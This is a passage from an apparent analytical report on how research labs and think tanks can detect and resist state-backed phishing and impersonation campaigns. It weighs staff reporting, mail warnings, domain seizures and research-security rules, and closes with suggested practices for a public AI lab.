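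Security teams need to read reports quickly because the first click may come as soon as the first report. Rozema and Davis examined 17 fake emails that drew both clicks and reports. In nine cases, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked, typically by about half an hour. A team that read its reports the next morning would lose that time.

It is less clear how to get people to report phishing. According to SpamTitan, Verizon found that 5 per cent of employees normally reported a simulated phishing email, compared with 21 per cent of those with recent training. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and employers that train staff frequently may also encourage reporting in other ways.

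In Rozema and Davis's trial, 9.7 per cent of trained employees reported the email, compared with 8.9 per cent of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their early poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), showed a 37 per cent increase in reporting from interactive training, but in the full study the increase was about 11 per cent and not statistically significant.

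Rewards didn't increase reporting in the 2024 experiment by Lain and colleagues. Feedback looks more promising. In their earlier study, people who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more, although some of them may have been keener to report from the start. Hydari and colleagues found that when the training page explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails, clicking on one phishing email no longer made them much more likely to click on the next.

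Reporting works less well when an attacker writes to very few people. If each recipient has a 21 per cent chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one will report it is 99 per cent with 20 recipients but only 38 per cent with two. TA419's few targets may have worked at several institutions, so labs and think tanks would have to share their reports to notice such a campaign.

Systems for reporting suspicious messages also have to cover phones, because a report button in an email program doesn't help a researcher who receives a fake invitation on WhatsApp. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives a median click rate of 2 per cent in phone-based tests, compared with 1.4 per cent by email. Keepnet sells such tests, and Verizon struggled to find companies that ran them.

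### Warnings from employers, providers and governments

Warnings displayed above the fake emails produced the strongest result in the 15-month study. Employees clicked 3,964 times without a warning, 1,427 times with a short one and 1,289 times with a detailed one. This effect is much larger than any found for training in the randomised trials.

The company knew which emails were fake, but a real filter must first find something suspicious, which is difficult in a harmless opening email. A mail system can flag messages from addresses that have never written to the recipient before. This would catch a false colleague's new account, but it would also flag every honest student who writes for the first time, so researchers might soon ignore the warning.

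Google and Microsoft also alert people they believe government-backed hackers have targeted. An alert doesn't necessarily mean the hackers got in, but it gives the account's owner a good reason to adopt a login key. There seem to be no public figures on how many people do so. Google's monitoring exposed the attack on Giles in 2025, but only after the hackers had entered his account.

Public warnings usually come too late to stop the campaign they describe. Hackers impersonated the chairman of a US House committee in July 2025, and SecureWorld reported the committee's warning in September. Proofpoint published its findings on TA419 about 12 weeks after the July 2026 campaign began. Companies and investigators can warn known targets privately much sooner, but targets they haven't identified have to wait for the public warning.

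A warning can still help with the next campaign. In December 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) said that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since at least 2023, sometimes to ask about US policy. It told recipients not to assume that a message claiming to be from a current or former official was authentic. Seven months later, TA419 used the name of a former White House official.

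Some older advice has also held up well. In 2023, the FBI and its partners warned about official emails from unofficial addresses, and the woman who deceived Giles two years later wrote from such an address. He still missed it, so a list of warning signs doesn't guarantee that someone will notice one during a convincing conversation.

People at high risk can also get individual help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice for them, including academics. Citizen Lab investigates attacks on civil society, and Access Now runs a security helpline for activists and journalists. The evidence that this help works comes from individual cases. It has most clearly helped by limiting damage. In the Human Rights Watch case, for example, investigators helped remove the attackers' device from compromised accounts.

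### Domain seizures, sanctions and criminal charges

Microsoft has repeatedly obtained court orders to take over web domains that state hackers use. It took 99 from Charming Kitten in March 2019 and 50 from Kimsuky that December. In October 2024, Microsoft and the US Justice Department together seized more than 100 domains that Star Blizzard had used. Governments have also imposed sanctions and charged individual hackers.

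| Group | Action | Active again by |
|---|---|---|
| Mabna Institute | US charges and sanctions, March 2018 | August 2018 |
| Charming Kitten | Domain seizure, March 2019 | August 2019 |
| Kimsuky | US sanctions, 30 November 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| Star Blizzard | Domain seizure, October 2024 | Mid-November 2024 |

These gaps lasted at most about five months, and the true gaps may be shorter because hackers can resume before anybody notices, and some may never have stopped. Kimsuky's entry is based on the forged think-tank invitation in the FBI's 2024 advisory, which the group sent 32 days after the sanctions. Star Blizzard returned with invitations to a WhatsApp group, so the seizure may have prompted it to change its methods.

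US prosecutors charged men linked to Chengdu 404 in 2020, but SecurityWeek reports that TA415, which operates under that company's name, was targeting trade experts in 2025. That year, Charming Kitten still had what Check Point Research called a "large and evolving" set of phishing sites.

Action against a criminal service has had a clearer effect. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to the service Tycoon2FA fell by 92 per cent after a disruption in March. Many criminals depended on that one platform, whereas a state group can register new domains for a few dollars each and keep paying its staff. The figure doesn't show how many customers moved to a competitor.

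A seizure can still cut off an attack in progress and reveal some of its victims. Criminal charges make foreign travel risky for hackers, as the arrest of Amir Barati in Montenegro suggests. But no published comparison shows that any of these measures reduced a state group's phishing of researchers for long, so a lab shouldn't count on them for protection.

### Research-security rules and their cost

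Governments also expect universities to manage the risks of working with foreigners. In the United States, a 2021 presidential memorandum called for research-security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding. The programmes cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. Under Britain's Trusted Research guidance, academics should consider who is behind a proposed collaboration and what they might want from it. A related campaign, Think Before You Link, encourages people to report suspicious approaches on professional networking sites and cut off contact.

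This advice is well suited to dealing with fake recruiters but less suited to fake journalists, because a reporter with a few questions isn't offering a contract, grant or trip that would normally trigger a review. No trial appears to have tested whether research-security programmes reduce successful impersonation.

Critics argue that such rules discourage useful collaboration and cast suspicion on people from particular countries. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, supports their concern. Many of the academics it prosecuted were of Chinese descent, and prosecutors often accused them of hiding foreign ties, not of spying. Several cases collapsed. When the department ended the programme, it acknowledged that grouping cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

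Such suspicion can also weaken security. A Chinese researcher who fears an investigation may not tell the university about a strange message from Beijing, even though they may be among the first to receive one.

A lab can check identities without considering nationality. Most of the hackers described here didn't pose as people from their own countries, so suspicion of Chinese or Iranian names would have missed most of their approaches and might have made those posing as Americans seem safer. Charles Chen, the supposed Stanford student, is an exception, but checking whether he was enrolled would have exposed him regardless of his surname.

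This doesn't fully answer the objection, since staff can apply a neutral rule unfairly. It helps if the people who receive reports of strange messages have no role in discipline or immigration matters. Even a fair rule can burden honest strangers. A student at a little-known university may have no staff page and no mutual acquaintances, and may write from Gmail because everyone there does. A lab can still answer such students' questions about published work without verifying their identity.

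### What a public AI lab could adopt

A lab could let its staff discuss published work with anyone and require a second-channel check only for riskier requests, such as those for unpublished results or private views on policy, and for unexpected files, sign-in pages and instructions to change an account. If each of 100 researchers made two five-minute checks a week, the lab would spend about 17 hours a week on them, which is significant in total but only ten minutes per person.

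The lab could also make checks easier for outsiders by publishing a phone number and an address where they can ask whether a member of staff really sent a message. Its researchers should expect such calls and not take offence. An analyst who received an invitation from someone posing as an employee could then expose the deception in a few minutes, and the lab would learn that somebody was using its name.

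Staff also need one contact who accepts reports from any channel, including WhatsApp and personal email. That person should promptly thank people who report a message and tell them what it turned out to be. People who have already answered an impostor should be able to say so without punishment, because otherwise the lab may never find out what they revealed. Short reminders about recent pretexts could replace some of the longer training, where the law or the lab's insurer allows it.

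Labs and think tanks in the same field could agree to share suspicious approaches with each other within a day, with the recipient's name removed. If two recipients had compared their invitations from TA419, they might have realised before either of them clicked that the projects didn't exist.
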